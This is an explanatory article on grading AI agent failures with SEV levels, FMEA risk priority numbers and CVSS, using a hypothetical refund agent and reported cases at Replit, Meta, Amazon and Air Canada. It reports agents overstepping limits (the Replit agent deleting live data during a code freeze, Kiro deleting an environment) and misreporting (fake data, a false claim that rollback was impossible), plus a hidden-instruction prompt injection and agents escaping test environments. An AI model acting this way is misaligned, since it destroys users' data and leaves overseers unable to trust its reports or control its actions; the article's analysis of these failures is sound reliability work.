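# Grading the severity of AI agent failures with software-incident and reliability-engineering scales

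## Severity, priority and risk: the basic terms

Severity grading gives a failure a level or score according to how bad its consequences are. Software companies grade outages with SEV levels, a short numbered scale on which SEV 1 is the worst. Engineers in aerospace and car making rank the ways a part or process can fail by a risk priority number, the product of three ratings. Security teams score software weaknesses from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). All three methods are older than the AI agents that engineers now want to apply them to.

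An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no approval of each step. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes such systems as retrieving information, calling software tools, keeping a memory of earlier steps, planning sequences of actions and altering their environment. A reader can ignore a bad sentence from a language model, but an agent's mistake may be a payment or a deleted file, so people who run agents have good reason to want to grade these mistakes. However, the existing scales grade different kinds of thing, and even professionals use "severity", "urgency" and "risk" loosely.

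### The refund agent

In a hypothetical online shop, an AI agent handles refunds. It reads a customer's email, looks up the order, calls a payment tool and writes a reply. No staff member approves individual payments.

An incident is a particular event that did harm or disrupted a service. An agent that refunds a customer €80 twice has caused an incident because the shop lost €80, even though the payment tool worked and the reply went out. Many companies look only for disruption. According to *What is an Incident?*, PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, starts its own response when an employee thinks an unplanned disruption or degradation of service needs a coordinated effort. A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not, such as a second refund request that the payment provider rejects as a duplicate.

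Both events have the same cause. The payment tool is sometimes slow to respond, and when no confirmation arrives in time, the agent pays again. Paying again after a timeout is a failure mode, meaning a way in which a system can fail, whether or not it has yet done so. It existed on Monday, when nobody had lost any money, and an engineer could have identified it from the design then. It is also very ordinary. Pan and colleagues list timeouts among the causes of tool failure, and unlimited retries among the failures of an agent's control loop.

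Now a customer sends an email with an instruction in white letters on a white background to refund a year's worth of orders to some other account, and the agent acts on it. The flaw that makes this possible is a vulnerability. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in how an information system behaves that someone can exploit, with damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The guide is published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the non-profit that maintains CVSS.

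The two flaws differ in whether harm requires an attacker. The timeout can cost the shop money without anyone intending it. If a fraudster found a way to slow the payment tool down on purpose, the same flaw would also be a vulnerability, so the categories can overlap. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which commissioned CVSS, used an earlier, broader definition in *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004). It defined a vulnerability as any set of conditions that may lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and its examples included destroying data inadvertently. Under that definition, the timeout flaw arguably qualifies even without an attacker.

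Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, distinguish a hazard, which is a source of risk, from a harm, which is the bad outcome once it has happened. Failure modes and vulnerabilities are hazards, while an incident has already caused harm. The shop can grade Tuesday's incident by counting what it lost, but anyone grading the hidden instruction before it has been used has to imagine the loss. For cases like this, FIRST has scorers assume a reasonable worst case, meaning a plausible path to exploitation, excluding far-fetched ones with enormous consequences.

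### Severity and its neighbours

Severity is how bad the consequences of a failure are, regardless of how likely it is. Priority is a problem's place in the queue to be fixed. Atlassian's *Understanding incident severity levels* gives two examples of how they can differ. A typo in a company's homepage headline has low severity because it stops nobody from doing anything, but the business may want it fixed within the hour because it is embarrassing. A bug that crashes an app is severe for the users it affects, but if it reaches only 0.05% of users, other work may come first.

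Atlassian does not address a difficulty in the second case. The crash is severe for each person it affects but slight when summed over the customer base. The refund agent raises the same question of whether it is worse to withhold €2,000 from one customer or €1 from each of two thousand. People will grade such failures differently unless the definition of severity specifies whether it means harm to each person or total harm.

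It is better to keep severity, urgency and priority separate, although Atlassian treats priority as a measure of urgency and PagerDuty's *Severity Levels* defines lower-numbered severities as more urgent. Urgency is how much worse things get with each hour of delay. Suppose an agent has queued forty duplicate refunds of €5, which the bank will send at six this evening. The loss would be a trivial €200, but the shop cannot stop it after six, so the matter is urgent. Suppose an auditor also finds that the agent sent €60,000 to a fraudster last winter and that the money cannot be recovered. That failure is far more severe, but it can wait until tomorrow morning. Priority depends on both severity and urgency, and on other factors such as how long the repair takes and who is free to do it.

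Likelihood is how often a failure happens, or the chance that it will, and risk combines the two. Touzet and colleagues take their definition from an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51: the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Pan and colleagues write it for AI systems as a product,

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

where the first factor is the probability that the system breaks a rule, such as a safety or permission limit, and the second is the average severity of the violations that do occur.

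Two failures can differ far more in severity than in risk, as these invented figures illustrate. The shop's agent makes 10,000 refunds a month. One refund in 500 goes out twice, at an average loss of €80, so the risk is €0.16 per refund, or €1,600 a month. One refund email in 50,000 carries a hidden instruction that works, at an average loss of €20,000, so the risk is €0.40 per refund, or €4,000 a month. The second failure is 250 times as severe but carries only two and a half times the risk. If the shop adds a check that stops nine in ten of the hidden instructions, their risk falls to €0.04 per refund, a quarter of the risk from double payments, but their severity is unchanged because a successful attack still costs an average of €20,000.

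The formula needs care for two reasons. First, Pan and colleagues point out that severity in agents is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Even before the new check, the shop would expect a successful attack only about once in five months, so most months would show no loss, and a manager who looked at a single quarter could easily conclude that there was no danger. Second, the formula needs severity in units that can be multiplied, such as euros. SEV levels give only an order, with no distances between them, so multiplying a level by a probability has no clear meaning.

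In 2004 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council presented the CVSS score as representing both the severity and the risk of a vulnerability. FIRST now says that the Base score, the part that stays constant over time and across users, measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known software flaws, also warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Severity in CVSS is still broader than the plain sense above, because the Base score also rises when a flaw is easier to attack. A flaw that an attacker can reach over a network scores higher than one that requires physical access, even if the damage would be identical.

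### What each scale grades

SEV levels grade events. On Atlassian's three-level scale, SEV 1 is a critical incident, such as a loss of customer data or a service that is down for everyone. SEV 2 is a major incident, such as a service that is down for some customers, and SEV 3 is a minor inconvenience. Tuesday's double refund would be a SEV 3 at most. SEV levels come from the working practice of software operations teams. There is no common standard, and organisations choose whether to have three, four or five levels, as the monitoring company Splunk explains in *Incident Severity Levels 1-5 Explained*.

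In practice, companies sometimes assign severity levels to conditions that have not hurt anyone. PagerDuty's examples of a SEV-1 include the discovery of a security vulnerability that exposes customer data, and its examples of a SEV-3 include a service that has lost its backup, so that one more breakdown would cause an outage. Treating such conditions as incidents is sensible because they need attention, but a company's list of SEV-1s then mixes actual harm with potential harm.

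Risk priority numbers grade failure modes in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways a system can fail, rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detection (how likely they are to catch it before it reaches the user), and multiply the three ratings. "Pays again after a timeout" would get one number covering every time it happens. The US military developed FMEA in the 1940s and documented it in 1949, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, and the method later spread to aircraft, cars and semiconductors. Barsalou (2024) notes in *75 Years of FMEAs* that some writers have credited Ford with creating it in 1977, although both Ford and Toyota were using it before then.

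CVSS grades vulnerabilities, so the hidden-instruction flaw can have a score even if nobody has ever sent the shop such an email, while Tuesday's incident cannot, because it involved no weakness that an attacker could exploit. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council commissioned CVSS in July 2003 because security vendors were scoring flaws by incompatible methods, and published it in October 2004; FIRST took it over in 2005, according to The Daily Swig's *Behind the scenes at the world’s most popular security vulnerability scoring system* (2019).

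A single attack can therefore receive three different grades without contradiction. If a fraudster tests the hidden instruction with a €5 refund, the event is a SEV 3. The vulnerability it revealed might score near the top of the CVSS scale, and the risk priority number of "acts on instructions in customer email" would depend on how often such emails arrive and whether anyone would notice the failure.

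### Three uses of a grade

People use grades to decide who responds now and what to fix first, and to compare systems or periods. A scale can work well for one of these purposes and fail for another, because different errors matter for each.

Teams have to decide quickly who responds to an incident. At Atlassian, a SEV 1 or SEV 2 alerts the on-call engineers at any hour, while a SEV 3 can wait for the working day. The scale only has to separate these two cases, and grades can err on the high side. PagerDuty tells staff who hesitate between two levels to assume the higher one and leave any argument for the review afterwards. This is good advice at night, because waking someone unnecessarily is better than risking hours of unattended damage.

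Deciding what to fix first requires estimating likelihood, because the failures being ranked will happen again or have not happened yet. SEV levels are poorly suited to this. In the invented figures above, the shop double-pays about twenty refunds each month. Graded singly, each is a SEV 3 and goes to the bottom of the list, and no grade reflects their combined cost of €1,600. FMEA is meant for ranking what to fix. Under the Department of Defense's 1980 military standard, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*, engineers begin the analysis early in the design phase to set priorities for corrective action before anything has failed.

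CVSS is used for both severity and priority. The National Vulnerability Database lists two common uses, calculating the severity of vulnerabilities on one's own systems and helping to decide which to repair first. The Base score alone is a weak guide to repair order because it leaves out the user's circumstances. FIRST gives the example of a flaw in a software library, which is code that many programs share. If a program never calls the faulty function, the severity for that program is 0, whatever the library's score. FIRST leaves it to users to add such facts, and score providers typically publish only the Base part.

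Comparison is the most demanding use of a severity grade, because the grade must mean the same thing everywhere. Atlassian advises companies to consider their team's size, on-call schedule, busy hours and frequency of incidents when they set their levels. This makes the levels fit each company but prevents comparison between companies. In Atlassian's own three-level scheme, a SEV 3 is a minor incident, while in the longer schemes it also describes, a SEV 3 could become a major incident if nobody acts quickly. Even within one company, grades are comparable only if different raters give the same case the same grade.

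Rounding up a severity grade is harmless during an incident, but it distorts later comparisons between teams. Unless someone corrects the grades afterward, a cautious team will appear to have worse incidents than a careless one. Similarly, when a vendor announces a vulnerability without giving details, National Vulnerability Database staff score it 10.0, the maximum. This protects users who must act on little information, but an analyst who ranked vendors by average score would partly be ranking them by how much they disclose.

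Comparing failure counts also requires a denominator. If the refund agent pays twice on 12 of 4,000 refunds in March and 15 of 10,000 in April, the number of double payments rises but the rate halves, from 0.30% to 0.15%. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the four manufacturers by total events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

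Knowing the miles driven was also not enough to tell whether a manufacturer was improving. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as a simple random process would produce. Once the analysis accounted for this extra variation, the fall was not statistically distinguishable from no change. For an agent, the equivalent of mileage would be hours of work or number of tool calls, and Pan and colleagues observe that records of AI incidents rarely include either.

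## How an agent's mistake differs from a software fault

SEV levels, risk priority numbers and CVSS scores come from fields where engineers can usually reproduce a failure, notice it when it happens and repair its cause. Agent failures are harder to reproduce, notice and repair. In July 2025 a software entrepreneur had most of these problems within a few days, and several people described the case in enough detail to show how its proper grade changed as facts came in.

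### The Replit deletion

Replit is a browser-based platform where people describe an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes the code, runs it and works on its database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who sell subscription software, had spent about nine days building an application with it and had declared a freeze on code and actions. His directives included the words "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze.

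SaaStr reports that the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. At the time, Replit used a single database for both development, where programmers try things out, and production, the live version with real data. Lemkin's team had not realised this. When some of its queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands that deleted live records.

SaaStr also reports eleven warnings in capital letters against changes during the freeze. That figure is less certain, because Lemkin may have been counting warnings about something else. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a Register article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quotes him on the eleven warnings just after his complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The deletion itself is not in doubt, since Replit's chief executive,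 Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged it and called it "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025).

When Lemkin pressed for an explanation, the agent generated a confession that it had run commands without permission. He asked it to score the damage out of 100, and it produced 95. It also generated a false claim that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, was impossible because every version of the database was gone.

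On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Neon, whose database technology Replit's checkpoints use, had also announced that each checkpoint kept both code and data. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks.

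Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it "manually", while a news report quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. SaaStr calls the recovery successful but doesn't give the number of restored records.

### How the grade moved

On 18 July the evidence pointed to a SEV 1, because customer data seemed to be permanently lost. If anyone had doubted whether business contacts count as customer data, PagerDuty's rule of choosing the higher severity when in doubt would have settled the rating.

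A day later the incident deserved a lower grade, because the permanent loss had become an interruption. SaaStr was still building the application, and the company's account mentions no outside users who lost service. On those facts a SEV 3 is defensible, or a SEV 2 for a company that depended on the contacts.

Over the same days, the failure mode came to look worse. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in tools like Replit, and he said the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. Replit's other customers had also been exposed, because the platform had routinely used one database for both testing and live data. The next deletion could have hit a shop with thousands of orders in progress. The incident's grade should therefore have fallen while the failure mode's grade rose, and a company that kept a single grade for both would have got one of them wrong.

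Public registers kept the early account of the incident, in which the data was lost. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), refers to "permanent data loss" in a passage marked as AI-generated. The entry is dated 19 July, the day Lemkin reported that the data had been recovered. The AI Incident Database's title for the case also ends in "Loss of Production Data". An analyst who graded incidents from these entries would rate this one as more severe than it was.

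### The same input, different actions

FMEA gives each failure mode one occurrence rating, which assumes that the failure occurs at a reasonably stable rate. An agent can approve a refund on one run and refuse it on the next, even when the request is identical.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how common this is. The Princeton group ran each task five times and recorded the share of runs that succeeded, p. The variance of a success-or-failure result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the task's consistency:

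1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The agent's outcome consistency is the average of its scores on all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, because the measure depends on repeatability, not quality. A task with four successes out of five scores 0.36. A task with three, as in the paper's example of an airline agent deciding on a refund, scores 0.04.

The consistency measure can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task averages about 0.23. Engineers can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but they can't do this with the second because it could fail any task. With only five runs, the measure slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2, although its true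 consistency is 0.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero where it was adjustable.

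Outcome consistency was low for every model, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, rose moderately over 24 months on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

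Each benchmark was run with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might give different results. The published version corrects the outcome-consistency calculation stated in an earlier preprint, so scores quoted from that preprint need checking. The models ran at zero temperature, so the findings somewhat understate the variation that companies allowing more randomness should see.

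The results on wording may matter even more for FMEA, because an occurrence rating measured on one set of phrasings may not hold for real customers. Most of the models still performed well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, but several lost accuracy when the same instruction was reworded. Rabanser and colleagues argue more generally that classical reliability needs an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that agents currently have none of these.

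### Permissions decide the harm

The Replit agent's commands removed a business's records because they ran on the live database. The same error on a separate test database would have meant a few minutes' work, so its severity depended on which database the agent could access.

The severity of an agent's mistake depends on what the agent is allowed to do as well as on the flaw. A CVSS Base score doesn't account for whether a customer lets an agent read orders or delete them. FMEA works better because engineers analyse a particular system, but their severity rating is no longer valid once someone gives the agent a new tool. Capping automatic refunds at €50 would change the worst case for the refund agent without altering the model. Pan and colleagues advise companies to describe an agent's work as carefully as they would a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as they would that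 of an untrusted service account (a login that belongs to a program).

### Failures that look like successes

SEV levels are assigned only after someone notices a problem, and FMEA's detection rating depends on engineers being able to estimate how often checks will catch a failure. Shortly before he reported the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports. A monitor that checks whether a database responds and contains rows would not detect that the 4,000 people in it are fictional.

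A correct result can also hide a failure. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' illustrations, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a reference number. The caller turns out to be the account holder, so no one is harmed, but anyone who guessed a reference number could exploit the same shortcut. A grader who looks only at outcomes will record a success, although the event was closer to a near miss.

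The agent's own confidence does little to help catch such cases. After each task, the Princeton group asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it was of its work. On τ-bench, all the agents were badly overconfident, and most agents' ratings distinguished correct from incorrect work no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

### Broken instructions and false reports

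An instruction in a prompt makes some actions less likely, whereas withholding a permission prevents them. An FMEA table lists the existing controls against each failure, and an engineer who treats these two as equivalent will give a detection or occurrence rating that is too favourable. In the Replit case, the agent had been told not to make changes, but SaaStr says that the platform's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce.

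An agent's false reports make the evidence for a severity grade less reliable. Responders usually grade an incident from error messages and the system's own status, and in the first hours Lemkin's main source on the extent of the loss was the agent that had caused it. The agent's confession was also poor evidence, because its explanation that it had "panicked" was generated text and the score of 95 came from a system that was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's answer instead of relying on it.

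### Bad advice in human hands

An agent can do harm simply by making a false statement. SaaStr says the agent's false claim about rollback nearly prevented the recovery. If Lemkin had believed it, his inaction would have made a temporary loss permanent, and a reviewer might have blamed him.

In the best-documented case, an Air Canada chatbot that could only answer questions told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund because its actual policy didn't allow it. Rabanser and colleagues recount that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity, and that a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. The failure was wrong advice rather than an outage, so under PagerDuty's definition there might have been no incident to grade.

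CVSS has a similar gap, because it scores damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which a technician then follows. The physical damage would happen in the workshop, outside the software. Reviewers often rely on a person to catch an agent's mistakes, but a person who trusts the agent's advice can also cause harm by acting on it.

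### No single line to repair

After a software fault, engineers correct the code, confirm that the failure is gone and lower its severity rating. After its agent's mistake, Replit began automatically separating development from production databases, improved its restore functions, gave the agent access to the documentation and started work on a mode that lets users plan without changing anything.

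These repairs affect a severity grade differently. Separating development from production limits the damage. Replit's *Development and production* now states that once users have published an application, later development changes "don't directly modify live data". Access to documentation only makes a false answer about recovery less likely. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

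Pan and colleagues observe that repairing an AI system may mean retraining a model or tightening the checks on its actions. They want companies to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or policy changes, because earlier evidence may no longer apply. Replit's rollback feature is an example of how evidence can go out of date. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default, and production data needs a separate restore. The answer that was wrong in July 2025 would be closer to the truth today, although its claim that the data could not be recovered would still be wrong.

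### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues propose sorting AI failures by where they arise. In their example, agents in a set of cybersecurity evaluations found a way out of their test environment (Level 1), continued past the intended boundary (Level 2) and affected real systems without authority (Level 3), while the people running the tests had weak oversight of them (Level 4). The Replit deletion fits these levels in much the same way.

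| Level | What fails | In the Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or supporting software | The agent generated a false statement that no rollback was possible |
| 2. Operational loop | The cycle of reading, planning and acting, with its checks and stopping rules | The agent met empty query results with destructive commands instead of stopping |
| 3. Agentic conduct | The limits on authority, honesty, privacy and safety | The agent deleted live data during a freeze |
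| 4. Network and governance | The arrangements among several agents, or human oversight | Replit let the agent write to live data and had no enforceable freeze |

The levels help assign repairs, since different people own the model, the loop, the permissions and the oversight. They do not measure severity, so a Level 4 failure is not inherently worse than a Level 1 failure, though anyone used to SEV numbers could easily assume it is.

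The levels also overlap. Pan and colleagues place a skipped stopping rule at Level 2 and an action beyond the agent's authority at Level 3, but the Replit agent did both when it broke the code freeze. Escaping a test environment is an odd fit for a component failure, since it may only show that the model is capable. Pan and colleagues accept that a severe incident can span all four levels. Two reviewers who each had to pick one level for the Replit case could reasonably choose differently.

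### The objection from ordinary software

Much of this may be familiar to experienced engineers. Programs that run on many machines at once also fail unpredictably, because the result can depend on which message arrives first. In 1985 Jim Gray, then at the computer maker Tandem, wrote about "Heisenbugs", faults that tend to vanish when someone reruns the program.

A stronger example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that routed the firm's orders. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a retired function. On the eighth server, the flag still switched on that function. Years earlier, engineers had moved the counter that stopped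 the function once an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. Knight made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

The case resembles the agent failures in several ways. Identical orders had different outcomes depending on which server handled them. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. The router was allowed to trade far beyond what the firm could afford. During the emergency, engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them.

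On this evidence, variation between runs is a difference of degree between agents and ordinary software. The variation that Rabanser and colleagues measured with the temperature at zero came from ordinary computing causes such as rounding and the load on shared servers. An agent's long chain of decisions gives small differences more chances to grow. Agents also differ in degree on three other problems that ordinary software already had: harm that depends on permissions, failures that pass unnoticed and people who make things worse. The scales already handled these problems imperfectly, and agents make them more frequent.

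With present methods, repairing an agent's model differs in kind from repairing ordinary software, though repairing the system around the model is nearly the same. Deleting the retired function would have permanently fixed the fault behind Knight's failure. Separating Replit's databases is a similar repair, because access rights are ordinary software. But nobody can find and delete the part of a language model that led it to act during a freeze. Retraining may make such actions rarer, and engineers then have to measure how much rarer.

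The clearest differences in kind are in how agents follow instructions and how they report. Knight's router did what its code specified. An agent receives its instructions as text, which influences its next action but doesn't guarantee it, so it can break a clear rule. Ordinary software also gives false reports, such as a dashboard stuck on yesterday's figures, but programmers fixed the form of those reports in advance. The router could not have given an engineer a plausible but false explanation of why a shutdown was impossible. The Replit agent did something very close to that, which is a good reason to grade agent incidents from logs that the agent cannot write to. Pan and colleagues propose a similar separation, in which every tool call passes through a checkpoint the agent can neither disable nor alter.

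## SEV levels applied to agent incidents

Responders can use logs that an agent cannot alter to find out what it did, but they still have to choose a SEV level, often within minutes and before anyone knows the cause. SEV scales suit this situation because the level determines how many people to wake and whom to inform, and the team can change it as facts arrive.

### Declaring, raising and lowering a SEV

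Rootly, which sells incident-management software, gives an example of a level changing within an hour. At 14:02 an engineer notices that customers in one region cannot check out and declares a SEV 2. By 14:15 a second region is failing and the error rate has doubled, so the incident commander, who directs the response, raises the level to SEV 1. The change automatically alerts more engineers and the company's leaders. At 14:40 a rollback limits the problem to one feature, and the commander lowers the level back to SEV 2.

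A severity level settles several decisions at once, so staff don't have to argue for each step while the service is down. On PagerDuty's scale, a SEV-1 commits them to paging an incident commander, informing colleagues and executives, and notifying the public.

*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a study of failures in the data centres of Facebook, now Meta, describes the three-level scale the company used. SEV 1 examples include an "entire Facebook product or service outage", the loss of a data centre and an outage across several products. SEV 2 examples include "service outages that affect a particular Facebook feature", regional network problems and the failure of an internal tool that puts the site at risk. SEV 3 is the lowest level and by far the most common. Among 2017 incidents involving the switches that connect racks of servers, about 85% were SEV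 3, 10% SEV 2 and 5% SEV 1.

Unlike Rootly, Facebook never lowered a SEV level as repairs progressed, because the level recorded the incident's "high watermark". In Rootly's example, the checkout failure ends the afternoon as a SEV 2, but at Facebook it would have stayed a SEV 1. Rootly's rule is better for deciding how many people should still be working at 14:40, but Facebook's is better for counting serious incidents at the end of the year, since a quick repair doesn't remove one from the total. A company could easily store both the peak and current levels. Without the peak, its yearly figures will depend on how diligently commanders downgrade incidents.

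### Meta's SEV 1

In March 2026 The Information reported an incident at Meta, citing internal communications and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to the open-source agent OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

The employee who had asked the question followed the agent's wrong answer. For almost two hours, engineers without authorisation could access internal data about employees and users, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). Meta classified the incident as a SEV 1. A Meta employee told The Information that other security issues had also contributed to the severity, so the agent's advice may not fully explain the grade.

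Meta confirmed the incident but disputed the agent's part in it. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge, as quoted in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, that "no user data was mishandled" and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, which a footer disclosed and the employee's own reply acknowledged. Clayton also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that the engineer who acted on the response could have prevented the exposure by checking further.

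The reply is right that the agent changed no permissions. An employee changed them, and Meta's systems let one person do so based on a forum post. But publishing the answer was also an action, and the agent did it without approval. If the agent had sent its answer only to the engineer who asked for the analysis, the engineer could have checked it before anyone else relied on it. The footer was weak mitigation, since the employee read the labelled answer and followed it anyway.

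### What Meta graded

Meta has not explained its grade, but the facts suggest that the reason was the exposure of data. Atlassian's SEV 1 examples include a breach of confidentiality or privacy, and don't require that anyone misuse the data. Exposing user data to unauthorised staff for two hours fits that wording. It doesn't fit Facebook's older examples for SEV 1 and SEV 2, which are outages and network faults, so Meta must now be using broader definitions or a separate scale for security.

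The harm done does not explain the incident's grade well. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made data public. Outsiders cannot check this finding, which Meta made about its own staff. If it is correct, a scale that counted only completed harm would have put the incident near the bottom.

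The agent's conduct doesn't explain the SEV 1 rating either. If the employee had ignored the advice, the agent would still have posted a wrong answer without permission, but it is hard to imagine anyone declaring a SEV 1 over an ignored forum post. If a human colleague had written the same bad advice, the data would have been just as exposed, and the level would presumably have been the same. An analyst can therefore learn very little from the rating about how Meta's agents behave.

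Reports disagree about where SEV 1 ranks on Meta's scale. Privacy Guides, NDTV, The Decoder and Futurism call it the second-highest level, while Tech Times' *Meta's Rogue AI Agent Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) calls it the highest. The four-to-one majority counts for less because most of these outlets relied on the same article in The Information. Surfing Complexity's *Another way to rate incidents* (2025) explains that some organisations start numbering at 0 and others at 1. Facebook's older scale had nothing above SEV 1, so if the majority is right, the company has since added a level.

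### Amazon's disputed outages

An agent was more directly involved in an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in mid-December 2025. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The 13-hour outage interrupted a tool that customers use to calculate their costs.

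Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result, that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that AWS called the AI tools' involvement a coincidence. But The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

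Both accounts of the December incident can be true. The access controls explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage. To call the agent's involvement a coincidence, Amazon would need further evidence, such as data showing that people with that access make the same choice about as often.

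The parties also disagree about a second AWS incident, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said that the incident did not affect a customer-facing service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon published no SEV level for the December event. Under Atlassian's definitions, it would be a SEV 2 because a customer-facing service was unavailable to some customers.

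*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026. One kept shoppers from checkout, account details and prices for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, wrote to staff about a string of SEV 1s, Amazon's most severe class. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single change caused widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg adds that, according to the newspaper, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

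Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because, it says, its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. Much like Meta in its defence, Amazon blames the person who followed the advice and the systems that failed to contain the mistake.

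Public accounts don't give a SEV level for each of the four incidents or identify the one that involved the bad advice. The six-hour outage may have been a different incident, since Amazon attributed it to an erroneous software deployment. It would therefore be wrong to cite the episode as a SEV 1 caused by an AI agent, although headlines suggest that it was.

SEV counts can't settle the dispute either, because a rise could come from fewer engineers, more AI-assisted changes or both. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more SEV 2s each day. At Amazon, a SEV 2 is an incident that needs a rapid response to avoid an outage. Amazon rejects the claim that the cuts increased outages.

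### Microsoft's P0 to P3 levels

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of software and guidance for controlling agents, comes with a severity scale that refers to agents' conduct. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* has responders assign a severity level and a category within 15 minutes of detecting an incident.

| Level | Definition | Examples | Response time |
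|---|---|---|---|
| P0, critical | The agent caused, or is causing, harm to people or systems | Unauthorised payments, a breach of personal data | Under 1 hour |
| P1, high | The agent bypassed a policy and could do harm if unchecked | A successful hidden instruction, a kill switch that fails | Under 4 hours |
| P2, medium | The agent behaved abnormally, with no confirmed harm | Unexpected tool calls, gaps in the audit log | Under 24 hours |
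| P3, low | A governance setting is wrong, with no effect on users | A misconfigured rule, missing documentation | Under 1 week |

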